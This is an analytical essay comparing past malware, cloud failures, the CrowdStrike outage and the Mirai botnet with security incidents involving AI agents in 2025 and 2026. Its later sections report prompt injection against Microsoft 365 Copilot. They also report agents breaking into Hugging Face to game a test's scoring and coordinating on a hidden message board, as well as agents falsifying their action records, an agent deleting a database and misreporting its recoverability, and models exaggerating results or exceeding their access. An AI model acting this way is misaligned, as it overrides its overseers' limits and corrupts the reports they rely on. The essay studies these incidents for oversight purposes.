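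| Source | Devices | What counted | Share affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lever and colleagues | US carrier, 21 days in 2012 | Lookup of a name used by phone malware | 0.0009% |
| Truong and colleagues | 55,278 Android devices, 2013 | App on a malware list | 0.26% or 0.28% |
| Raghuramu and colleagues | Over 2 million US subscribers, one week in 2013 | Security alert, including adware and data leaks | 0.17% (Android 0.39%) |
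| Google | Android devices with Play Protect, 2018 | Harmful app found by a scan | 0.45% |

The measured infection rate depends more on the definition of infection than on anything else. In the same carrier data that gave 0.0009%, about 8% of phones contacted at least one server with a record of malicious use. Very few of those phones may have had malware, since opening a web page on such a server would be enough. Google changed its definition in 2018, when it began counting apps that secretly click on advertisements and stopped counting apps that users had kept despite a warning. The reported fall from 0.56% in 2017 is therefore doubtful.

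Even so, the independent estimates are far below the alarming ones. A security company's claim of 32.8 million infected Android devices in 2012 implies an infection rate of 4.3%, and another company reported a rate of 2.61% among its users in 2013, mostly because of adware. The number of infected devices was still large. Google's 0.45% of more than 2 billion devices is over 9 million, about 25 times as many as Code Red infected, though no worm spread through them within hours.

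### What a malicious app has to get past

Malware faces several obstacles on phones, and the first is app review. Google uses software to score each app for risk before it enters the official store and sends suspicious ones to a human analyst. Apple reviews apps too.

The next is the digital signature, which shows that nobody has altered an app since the holder of a particular key signed it. Symbian, the leading smartphone system in 2006, began to refuse programs without a certificate from the company. According to Hypponen, this shut out effectively all the phone malware then known, unless the user turned the check off. It worked so well because none of the 300 or so malicious programs exploited a software flaw, so their creators had to persuade users to install them. Android's signatures offered less protection because developers could create their own keys. Truong and colleagues found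 544 malicious packages signed with one publicly available test key, which was also used to sign harmless apps that thousands of people used.

Unlike a program on Windows 95, a phone app runs in a sandbox, a separate space where it can use its own data but not other apps' data. It needs permission to use anything shared, such as the camera or the contact list. Google has narrowed some of these permissions. In 2018 it announced that only the user's chosen messaging app could access text messages, which made it harder for other apps to run up charges by sending them.

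The last obstacle is Google's ability to remotely disable or delete a harmful app on phones that already have it. None of the 55,278 devices in the Carat study had any of the malware on a list from 2010 and 2011, which suggests that old infections get cleaned up. Removal is not instant, though. Phones in the carrier study were still contacting the servers of ten malware families, nine of which were already publicly known.

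It is hard to tell how much each obstacle contributed. In 2018, 0.08% of Android devices that used only Google's store had a harmful app, compared with 0.68% of those that also installed apps from elsewhere. The store's review process may explain much of the difference, but people who install apps from elsewhere may also take more risks in general. The rate was also lower on newer versions of Android, at 0.18% for the latest compared with 0.65% for one from 2014. Better confinement of apps probably helped, but newer phones had also had less time to acquire harmful ones.

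Other factors may also explain why the epidemic stayed small. According to eWeek's *Do Smartphones Really Need Stronger Anti-Malware?*, Hypponen had credited the variety of phone systems and companies' control over them. Variety may have helped in 2006, but it became a weaker explanation as Android spread to billions of devices. Lever and colleagues suggest that an infected phone was worth less to a criminal than an infected PC.

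### A design that came after the PC worms

Apple sold the first iPhone in 2007 without letting other companies write programs for it. That October Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, announced in a letter that they could do so from February. *Apple to support 3rd party iPhone apps*, on Apple's Fed-Talk mailing list, reproduces the letter, which attributes the delay to the need to protect users from "viruses, malware, privacy attacks" and mentions serious viruses on other phones. Jobs admitted that requiring digital signatures on programs made a phone "less than 'totally open'" but called the requirement a step in the right direction (Thurrott (2007), in *Finally, Apple opens up the iPhone*). In October 2010 F-Secure knew of 463 malware families for Symbian and two for the iPhone (Hypponen (2010), in *Dialers are Back!*).

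Smartphones avoided a malware epidemic partly because PCs had suffered one. The two are therefore not independent trials, and one epidemic in two attempts is a poor basis for giving the next technology a 50% chance. *The Security Evolution of Core Technologies* leaves out smartphones, the clearest exception to its pattern of insecure beginnings. For AI agents, the number of earlier technologies that had epidemics matters less than whether developers have adopted the precautions that worked and whether those precautions suit agents.

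### What the design did not stop

In 2015 researchers disclosed Stagefright, a group of flaws in how Android handled video that an attacker could trigger with a multimedia message. They estimated that 950 million devices were vulnerable. Trend Micro's *Google Android Security Report* says that users' devices were spared. App review can't explain this, because the attack needed no app. Many of those phones never received a patch. University of Cambridge researchers estimated that year that, on average, about 87% of Android devices had been vulnerable to known flaws. As with the worst-case Windows worm, the fact that no disaster happened is only modest evidence that one was unlikely.

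Attackers also found ways around review. Later in 2015, an altered copy of Apple's software for building apps circulated in China. Developers who used it unknowingly put malicious code, later called XcodeGhost, into their apps, and Apple approved those apps. About 128 million people downloaded them, according to Apple emails from a later court case. On Android, criminals persuaded manufacturers or their suppliers to put malware on phones before they went on sale. Google counted more than 199 million installations of one malware family, Chamois, which also spread by other routes. Google explained that fooling one company was easier than fooling thousands of users or breaking Android's defenses.

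Commercial spyware does the most harm to each victim. In 2006 FlexiSpy could already copy someone's messages, but the spy needed the phone in hand to install it. ITBusiness.ca's *Smartphones* reported that by about 2008 Hypponen thought such tools were a likelier danger than viruses. The forecast was a good one. Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments, could later take over an up-to-date phone without its owner doing anything. WhatsApp said that in 2019 the spyware had targeted about 1,400 of its users, including journalists and human rights activists. That is roughly one user in a million, which would hardly affect the infection rates above, but the consequences for a dissident can include prison.

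For most people the main risk became fraud. Google (2026) reported blocking 1.75 million apps from its store in 2025, down from the 2.36 million it reported for 2024. Neither number measures infections, and the fall could mean that fewer criminals tried or that more succeeded. The newer defenses are better evidence of what criminals do. Android now stops people from turning off Play Protect during a phone call, because callers were talking victims into doing so. Google also blocked 266 million attempts to install apps that came from websites, messages and similar sources and asked for permissions useful for fraud.

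### Applying the phone model to agents

The sandbox suits agents less well than phone apps because many agents are useful for bringing together the email, files and accounts that a phone keeps apart. Huang's browser comparison was weaker for the same reason. Developers have still started to give agents narrower permissions. Anthropic's browser agent lets users grant access one website at a time and asks before it buys or publishes anything. In December 2025 Google described a design that limits Chrome's agent to websites relevant to the task, some of which it may only read. These restrictions depend on the task instead of the app, which suits agents better, but a person or a system has to decide correctly what the task requires.

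Asking the user for permission is the weakest part. The 2005 phone worm CommWarrior also needed the owner's permission to install. Victims told Hypponen that they had refused at first, but the prompt reappeared immediately and they could not use the phone until they agreed. An agent that asks for approval 50 times a day could wear people down in a similar way, even without an attacker.

Agent add-ons are starting to be reviewed too. OpenAI reviews other companies' apps before listing them in ChatGPT, and the makers of the agent OpenClaw began scanning add-ons in February 2026 after researchers found malicious ones. Review and remote removal should catch many plainly malicious add-ons, as they do on phones. They work less well against harmless add-ons that an attacker can misuse. A phone app's code usually stays the same until the next update, so a reviewer can test roughly what users will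 run. An agent's behavior also depends on what it reads after the review, so an email add-on that passed every test could still forward private files if a stranger tells the agent to in a message.

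## Cloud services and connected devices

Apple and Google can change a phone long after selling it, by updating its software or disabling a harmful app. Cloud services, which rent out computers and storage over the internet, have even more control because they own the machines. Makers of cheap cameras and routers often had no way to change a device after selling it, and for years no law required them to try. Cloud services and connected devices both grew quickly in the 2010s. Much of the difference in their security records comes from whether anyone had both the power and a reason to fix what customers were using.

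### Who secures what in the cloud

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, divides security work with its customers under its *Shared Responsibility Model*. AWS looks after the buildings, the hardware and the software that shares each machine among customers, while the customer looks after the operating system, the applications and the firewall settings. AWS calls its own part security "of" the cloud and the customer's part security "in" the cloud.

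Many cloud customers handled their share of security badly. In 2017 a researcher found that a contractor for the Republican National Committee had left files on about 198 million American voters in an AWS storage folder, called a bucket, that anyone on the internet could open. Other companies made the same mistake.

Unlike Windows 95, buckets "have always been private by default" (AWS 2022), so in each of these leaks someone with authority over the bucket had opened it, often without understanding the setting. In 2018 AWS added an overall control that blocks public access. It turned this on for new buckets that people created through its website, but not for those that customers' own software created. AWS took about four years to decide to extend the block to all new buckets, which it announced in *Advanced Notice* (2022). The rollout began in April 2023 and took less than a month, reaching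 every region by 27 April according to AWS's *Heads-Up*.

AWS could have left the problem to its customers under its own division of responsibilities. It presented the change as a way to apply good practice automatically. It probably also had a commercial reason, because cloud customers pay by the month and news reports about leaks tend to mention Amazon.

The change did not affect existing buckets, some of which publish files on purpose. Suppose a million buckets existed in April 2023 and 10,000 of them were open by mistake. If the total then doubles with no new mistakes, the share of exposed buckets falls from 1% to 0.5%, but the same 10,000 stay open. Only a count of exposed buckets before and after the change could show how many leaks it prevented, and AWS is best placed to publish one.

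Storage defaults also don't prevent mistakes in other settings. In 2019 a former AWS employee accessed data held by the bank Capital One through a misconfigured firewall. The breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, according to Banking Dive. The data came from credit card applications going back to 2005 and included birth dates, incomes and credit scores.

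The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, fined Capital One $80 million, or about 75 cents per person affected. The OCC (2020) faulted the bank for moving to the cloud without properly assessing the risks and for being slow to correct the problems. The Federal Reserve imposed no fine, and AWS distanced itself from the flaw, according to CIO Dive. In November 2019, AWS introduced a stricter version of the feature that the attacker had abused, at first as an option. Although the OCC fined Capital One, only AWS could make the mistake harder for other customers to repeat.

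### One faulty update on 8.5 million computers

The same access that lets a company repair all its customers' machines at once also lets it break them. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers and takes instructions from the cloud. On 19 July 2024 it sent out an update that made Windows crash. Nobody gained unauthorized access, so this was not a security incident, but it is the best evidence of the harm that can result when many customers rely on one supplier.

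CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. By then it had reached about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) explains that the update contained 21 fields of data, one more than the software was built to handle, and that the software crashed when it tried to read past the end of its list.

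A checking program should have caught the error, but it had a bug too. Engineers also trusted the update because four earlier ones of the same type had worked. That was weak evidence, because even if one such update in five were faulty, the chance of four good ones in a row would be 0.8^4, or 41%.

CrowdStrike released new versions of its main software in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But updates about new threats went to everyone at once, so machines running an older version could crash too. Withdrawing the faulty update protected only the machines that had not yet received it. Many of the others had to be repaired by hand because they couldn't start up to download a fix. About 99% were back online by 29 July.

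Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates the direct losses of the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, from the CrowdStrike outage. The insurer's average of $44 million "per Fortune 500 company" appears to cover only the 125 companies that the outage affected, since the average across all 500 would be about $11 million. Six airlines together lost about $860 million, nearly 0.5% of their annual revenue, while manufacturers lost about 0.001% of theirs. The worldwide total must be higher, since the estimate excludes smaller companies, hospitals outside the Fortune 500 and everyone outside the US.

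Insurance covered little of this. Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024) estimated the insured loss at $300 million to $1 billion. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated $400 million to $1.5 billion. CyberCube thought this might be the largest single loss in 20 years of cyber insurance, but far smaller than the extreme cases that insurers prepare for. It also said the losses would have been "far worse" if an attacker had used the same route to disable computers with ransomware.

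CrowdStrike offered its customers about $60 million in credits, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. That is about 1% of Parametrix's estimate. The company had strong reasons to fix the fault quickly, including protecting its reputation, but its customers paid for most of the damage.

The outage is also relevant to Geer and colleagues' proposal that no operating system should run more than half of the machines in a critical industry. A broker's estimate quoted by S&P Global put CrowdStrike's market share at only about 20%, so a 50% cap on overall market share would not have affected it. Yet every airline in the Fortune 500 lost money in the outage. To address this risk, a cap would have to apply industry by industry and cover security software as well as operating systems.

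CrowdStrike now sends threat updates out in stages and gives customers more control over when they arrive. If it had sent the faulty update to 1% of the 8.5 million machines first and then waited, about 85,000 would have crashed. But waiting leaves the other machines exposed when an update defends against a fast-spreading attack. The Slammer worm reached most of its victims within ten minutes, so an update delayed by even an hour would have come too late for most of them.

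### The Mirai botnet

Mirai was a worm that searched the internet for connected devices and tried a short list of factory-set usernames and passwords on each. When a login worked, the device became part of a botnet, which Mirai's operators used to flood websites with traffic. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) tracks the worm over seven months, partly using records of the probes it sent to 4.7 million monitored internet addresses.

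The Mirai worm infected about 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours. The number of infected devices doubled every 75 minutes, half as fast as Code Red's. It stayed between 200,000 and 300,000 during September 2016, peaked at 600,000 in late November and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. The worm's probes came from 55.4 million different addresses, more than 90 times the peak number of devices. Home devices often change address, so Antonakakis and colleagues counted only devices that were active at the start of each hour. Most of the devices they could identify were security cameras, video recorders and home routers, but about two thirds of the responses they collected could not be used to identify a device.

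In September Mirai attacked the blog of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, 35 times the average of earlier attacks on the site. The company that protected the blog stopped protecting it, and Krebs moved to a service run by Google. On 21 October the botnet attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find the addresses of websites, and many people could not reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter.

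Whoever attacked Dyn was probably targeting gaming services rather than the famous websites that were disrupted. The Dyn addresses under attack served Sony's PlayStation network, and the same botnet attacked other gaming companies that day. Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* describes the famous websites as collateral damage in a war between gamers. As with the Morris worm, the extent of the disruption is weak evidence of what the attacker intended.

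An incident rate would not have warned of the severity of Mirai's attacks, which depended on how many devices one person could direct at a single target. There were 8.4 billion connected devices by 2017, according to Computerworld's *Mirai botnet explained*, so Mirai controlled about 1 in 14,000 at its peak, which a manufacturer could have called an excellent record.

### Why nobody fixed the cameras

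A hijacked camera usually kept working, so its owner noticed nothing. The victims were elsewhere, with half of the targets in the United States and 41.5% of the infected devices in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam. The manufacturer had already been paid and would have earned nothing from years of updates. Anderson's theory of incentives fits this market even better than it fits Windows, because many manufacturers had no well-known brand to protect.

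Even manufacturers willing to fix their devices faced practical problems. Many devices could not receive updates remotely, and their makers had no record of who owned them. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but the factory password stayed the same, so the worm could infect it again.

In late November 2016, a new version of Mirai exploited a flaw in the system for managing routers remotely and knocked about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom routers offline. The company updated them automatically within days. Several other European networks had suddenly become some of the most infected, but they had dropped back down the list by 10 December. The cameras and recorders that made up the original botnet did not recover in this way.

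The comparison is imperfect. The new version's author later said he had wanted to control the routers silently, but the code was badly written and left 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers without a working connection. That gave the company a much stronger reason to act quickly than an attack on someone else's website would have. The incident also shows a risk in the remedy, because the attacker got in through the maintenance channel.

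Companies that could not repair the devices could still limit the harm. The number of infected devices on Telefónica's Colombian network fell by 98.5% between September and February, and Antonakakis and colleagues suspect that some internet providers had intervened.

### Laws and later botnets

Lawmakers dealt with passwords first. Since January 2020 California has required makers of connected devices to give each one its own password or make the buyer set a new one. Britain banned shared factory passwords in April 2024 and made manufacturers state how long they will provide security updates, though it did not set a minimum. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to fix vulnerabilities, normally for at least five years. Its main duties apply from December 2027, 11 years after the attack on Dyn, and neither it nor the earlier laws can update devices that are already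 installed.

Device botnets have since grown. Cloudflare, which protects websites from floods of traffic, reported in early 2026 that it had stopped an attack of 31.4 terabits per second in late 2025. That is about 50 times the size of the attack on Krebs. By January 2026, a botnet called Kimwolf had taken over about two million devices, many of them cheap television boxes.

The attack that Cloudflare stopped lasted 35 seconds, and hardly anyone noticed it. Defenses improved because a few large cloud companies built networks big enough to absorb such floods of traffic. So far, society has coped with unrepaired devices by depending more on these companies, whose own failures can affect millions of people.

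### Hosted and open-weight AI models

A hosted AI model runs on its provider's computers, where the provider can monitor use and cut off access. If a safeguard proves weak, the provider can replace it for every customer on the same day, including those who would never have installed a patch. The provider can also retire an old model, whereas AWS left old buckets as they were.

The comparison with the cloud is weaker for repairs. Blocking public access closes a storage bucket to outsiders, but retraining a model only makes a bad action less likely. The customer also decides which files and accounts an agent can reach. A provider may improve its model without knowing that a company has given an agent the password to its payroll system. If a breach follows, the provider may say, as AWS did after the Capital One breach, that customers are responsible for their own settings.

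Cutting off access works only if the provider notices the problem. CrowdStrike noticed quickly because its update crashed computers. An update that made a model slightly more willing to follow a stranger's instructions would change millions of agents at once, but they would all seem to be working normally. The provider may also cause the problem, as OpenAI did when agents in its own tests reached Hugging Face. And once hospitals and banks rely on a model for daily work, switching it off would cause an outage, so a provider might wait too long to do it.

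Anyone can download an open-weight model's files and run the model outside its developer's control. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone use it, so a known weakness could persist for years, as the factory passwords did.

This comparison is too pessimistic for well-meaning users. A company can replace a model file in an afternoon, while a camera that cannot take updates has to be thrown away. Many businesses run open-weight models through a cloud service, which can replace the model for them. Outsiders can also modify the files, so a fix does not have to come from the original developer.

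The comparison with Mirai's hijacked cameras understates the risk from malicious users. The cameras' owners did not know what their devices were doing, and most would presumably have accepted a free fix, but someone who downloads a model to attack others will refuse one. A closer precedent is Mirai's source code, which its author posted on a hacking forum on 30 September 2016. Researchers later found 33 separate groups of control servers, and the group behind the attack on Dyn, three weeks after the release, was not the original one. The author eventually pleaded guilty, but by then other people had had the code for months.

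A legal duty to repair would do little about such people. Companies that rent out the powerful chips that large models run on could refuse them as customers, much as some internet providers seem to have acted against Mirai, but that would not stop anyone whose model is small enough to run on a home computer.

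## Security incidents involving AI agents in 2025 and 2026

The security incidents involving AI agents in 2025 and 2026 have little in common. Some agents were doing ordinary work when an outsider hijacked them or a careless setup let them do damage. Others followed human attackers' instructions. Still others broke into outside organizations' systems during tests without being asked to. A precedent that fits one group may be useless for another. The history of SQL injection is a fair guide to hijacked agents, but it offers little help with an agent that breaks into another organization's systems to pass a test.

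### Agents hijacked or badly set up

EchoLeak, one of the best-known cases, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read its user's email and documents. The security firm Aim Security described it in June 2025. An outsider could email the user a prompt injection that made Copilot leak private data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said it knew of no customers who had been affected. EchoLeak was therefore a vulnerability rather than an incident, though people often cite it as an incident.

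Much of the alarm about OpenClaw also concerned what could have happened. OpenClaw is a free agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their email, files and chat accounts. It became popular in January 2026, and by the end of that month Censys, a company that scans the internet, had found more than 21,000 copies that outsiders could reach. Censys could not tell from the scan how many owners lost anything. Around the same time, the security firm Wiz found that Moltbook, a social network for these agents, had left its database open, exposing the login keys of 1.5 million agents. This was a conventional mistake, much like the storage buckets left open in 2017.

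Better evidence of theft comes from August 2025, when someone published infected versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. The malware prompted AI coding agents already installed on victims' computers to look for valuable files. The security firm GitGuardian counted more than 2,300 leaked passwords and keys. But the malware collected some of these without an agent's help, so it is hard to know how much worse the agents made the theft.

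In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database with no attacker involved. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives, and the agent's user, the investor Jason Lemkin, had told it to change nothing. The agent wrongly told him that the data could not be recovered, but he restored it. Replit then separated its customers' test databases from their live ones, a precaution that ordinary software companies had taken for decades.

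### Agents working for human attackers

Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand ransoms, some of them above $500,000. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes a mid-September campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

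According to the same report, Claude often exaggerated its results, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its claims. Anthropic did not name the victims, so outsiders cannot easily assess the harm.

Because Claude is a hosted model, Anthropic could stop the campaign by closing the accounts. It also warned the organizations involved. But a provider can monitor only its own service, so its reports are a poor basis for counting attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations, from hacking to fraud, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It cannot include operations that Anthropic failed to notice, or those that used an open-weight model on the attacker's own computers. A rise in disrupted operations could mean more attacks or better detection, as with CERT's reports.

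A person wanted the break-in in each of these cases, but no person wanted the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026. This is why Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, described it as the first cyberattack that AI had conceived and designed as well as carried out.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit vulnerabilities. It switched off some of the usual safeguards against hacking to find the limit of what the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

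The table combines the accounts that the two companies published between July and August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with others and notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym test, but they let it continue |
| 4 to 7 July | Agents overload a shared OpenAI service; staff repair it and testing resumes |
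| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and regain internet access |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents operate inside Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unknown AI agent |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

Hugging Face later recovered a record of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to its timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The agents averaged one action every 22 seconds for four and a half days. Most of the actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems.

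Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to an AI system that picks out serious security warnings. When staff asked commercial AI models to help analyze the attack, the models' safeguards made them refuse because the material looked like hacking. OpenAI had relaxed the safeguards on the attacking agents. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and finished in hours an analysis that it said would usually take days.

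OpenAI (2026) said in its first announcement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But according to the later timeline, the alert came only on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off, and it concerned their activity in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login details among the agents' stored files and contacted the company, and the two sets of evidence matched. It took nine days from the first entry into Hugging Face's systems to establish who was responsible.

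The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of code and took passwords and keys for several internal services. They also copied some private test data to a public page. Hugging Face found that they had read five customer datasets, all apparently related to the test, but had not altered the public models and datasets on its site. The agents also used four accounts on other companies' services. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace its credentials, and its staff worked around the clock.

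Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it issued a destructive command to the company's cloud services, it used a mode that only simulates the result. This caution limited the damage, so the outcome is little evidence of how strong Hugging Face's defenses were. The same was true of the Morris worm and the internet's defenses.

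### Why the agents did it

OpenAI invited three researchers to study the agents' behavior: two from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analyzed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

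The autonomous agent that Hugging Face had described was in fact about 700 agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and roughly 1,200 of them found the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. In a shorter summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI had also released to the public, accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

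Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring program. Both companies had first thought the agents wanted to steal the answers, but the agents had worked out how to produce those within hours of setting up the message board. They had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would check whether they had solved each task properly.

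OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. The agents could have passed by submitting their answers, so breaking into another company did not improve their score.

Faulty tasks also contributed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that some of those 198 probably had no solution. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that has learned never to give up is under strong pressure to cheat when it cannot finish a task honestly.

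In the transcripts, agents often recognized the problem. One wrote that using Hugging Face's systems was "arguably unauthorized". A second wrote that it should not do real harm, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Some refused to take part, and a few sabotaged the others' transfers of private data.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. That figure is alarming, but it excludes agents that had left the board earlier. The 700 attackers were at most about 3.5% of all the agents OpenAI launched, assuming that "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. This lower figure is too reassuring, because most agents never found the board and so never had to choose whether to join.

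The agents also studied how to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found altered records in about 7% of the transcripts, and all the alterations were small, obvious tests. The agents' stated aim was nearly always to deceive the scoring program and rarely to deceive people. This distinction matters for judging their motives, but much less for anyone who later relies on the records.

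*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* draws on six days at OpenAI's offices, under an agreement that excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation and most events outside 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. There was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. One reader on the forum LessWrong wanted investigators with the access and independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which examines US plane crashes. The findings about what the agents did are still strong because they rest on the transcripts, but the question of who at OpenAI should have stopped them depends almost entirely on the company's own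 account.

### Other companies' tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted others to review their own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. On 9 September, Anthropic added a fourth case that its first search had missed.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake connected them to the real internet. The cases therefore resembled the Hugging Face intrusion less than the headlines suggested, since OpenAI's agents knew they were attacking a real company. Anthropic still did not consider the mistake a full excuse, because it judged that the models had disregarded evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found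 no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

An experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, comes closer to measuring a rate. Agents based on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorized actions on the public internet in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Nextgov's *Hugging Face AI breach is 'most consequential hack' since Morris Worm* (2026). In the worst run, an agent invented online identities and tried to persuade a volunteer who maintained free software to accept malicious code. The volunteer refused, and investigators found no harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies the model as Claude Mythos 5 and notes that the testers had deliberately given it internet access. The agent therefore misused access it had been given, as an agent in ordinary use could, and containment had not failed.

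CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described a milder but more varied set of events. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, one model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police received it as spam, so it probably misled nobody, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. Some of the events happened during Anthropic's internal use of Claude rather than in tests, so the whole group is harder to dismiss as a problem with hacking exercises.

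Five organizations reported such behavior within about three months. The reports came close together in large part because companies were searching for it. Anthropic reviewed its transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure and urged other laboratories to do the same. We cannot tell from the dates of the announcements whether agents were misbehaving more often or companies had simply started looking.

### Why nobody can calculate an incident rate

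Several databases collect reports of AI incidents, but their totals do not measure the security of agents. The best-known, the AI Incident Database, accepts any event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. It recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before, according to Stanford University's AI Index. That total includes deepfakes and bad chatbot advice. The database also relies heavily on news reports, so its count rises when journalists cover AI more.

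The unit for counting incidents is as unclear for AI agents as it was for CERT. The Hugging Face intrusion could count as one incident, 700 attacking agents or 17,600 actions. Under CERT's rule, it would count as one incident. That is sensible for a list of emergencies, but it leaves out almost everything about the intrusion's size.

Exposure is even harder to estimate. Moltbook advertised 1.5 million agents, but Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind them. For the same incidents, the incident rate per agent would be about 88 times lower than the rate per owner.

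The disclosures about tests at least include some totals against which incidents can be counted. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic first searched 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and later widened the search to 481 million.

| Test records | Cases found | Records searched | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute | 10 runs with unauthorized actions | 122 | 1 in 12 |
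| Anthropic, first search | 3 break-ins | 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic, wider search | 4 break-ins | 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

Anthropic's rate falls about 2,500-fold between its first and second searches, although the number of known break-ins rose. Nearly all of the added transcripts presumably came from settings where a break-in was unlikely or impossible. Searching them gives good reason to think that Anthropic has not missed many more cases, but including them in the denominator makes the rate misleadingly low. The first search's denominator is more appropriate, although that search missed a case. The British figure is high partly because it counts any unauthorized action and partly because the agents had internet access and were given hacking tasks.

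None of these rates applies to agents in ordinary use, which normally have more safeguards. OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, and the tendency to attack its infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI stands to gain from it, and it covers only one kind of task. Agents in ordinary use also far outnumber those in tests, so even a much lower rate could produce more incidents.

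AI companies could keep better records. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a proposal for them to log every case in which an agent clearly violates its developers' or users' intentions, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. METR had already documented dozens of such cases across the main companies. For anyone to calculate an incident rate, the companies would also have to publish how many agents they ran, for how long and with what access.

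### The comparison with the Morris worm

At a conference in Las Vegas on 5 August, Rob Joyce, a former director of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, called the Hugging Face intrusion "the most consequential hack" and said he had to go back to the Morris worm for anything equivalent. He was comparing their effects on how people think about their infrastructure, and did not claim that the two events had similar causes or did similar damage.

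Joyce also thought organizations should immediately install patches on devices connected to the internet, without testing them first, because AI lets attackers exploit a new flaw before testing is finished. He accepted that this would make outages like CrowdStrike's more likely, but he preferred that risk to ransomware.

The Foundation for American Innovation essay cites Joyce but draws a more comforting lesson. It describes the intrusion as an accident that did little harm, with a domestic cause and motives that could be studied. The essay calls such accidents a gift because they let institutions prepare for attackers who will not explain themselves. It argues that society should build up its capacity to respond and avoid banning whole categories of experiments.

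| | Morris worm, 1988 | Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | A student's program, released on purpose | A company's test, meant to stay isolated |
| Behavior | Followed fixed instructions | Agents changed methods and shared discoveries |
| Reach | Perhaps 1,000 to 6,000 computers at many sites | Deep access at one company, plus accounts on four other services |
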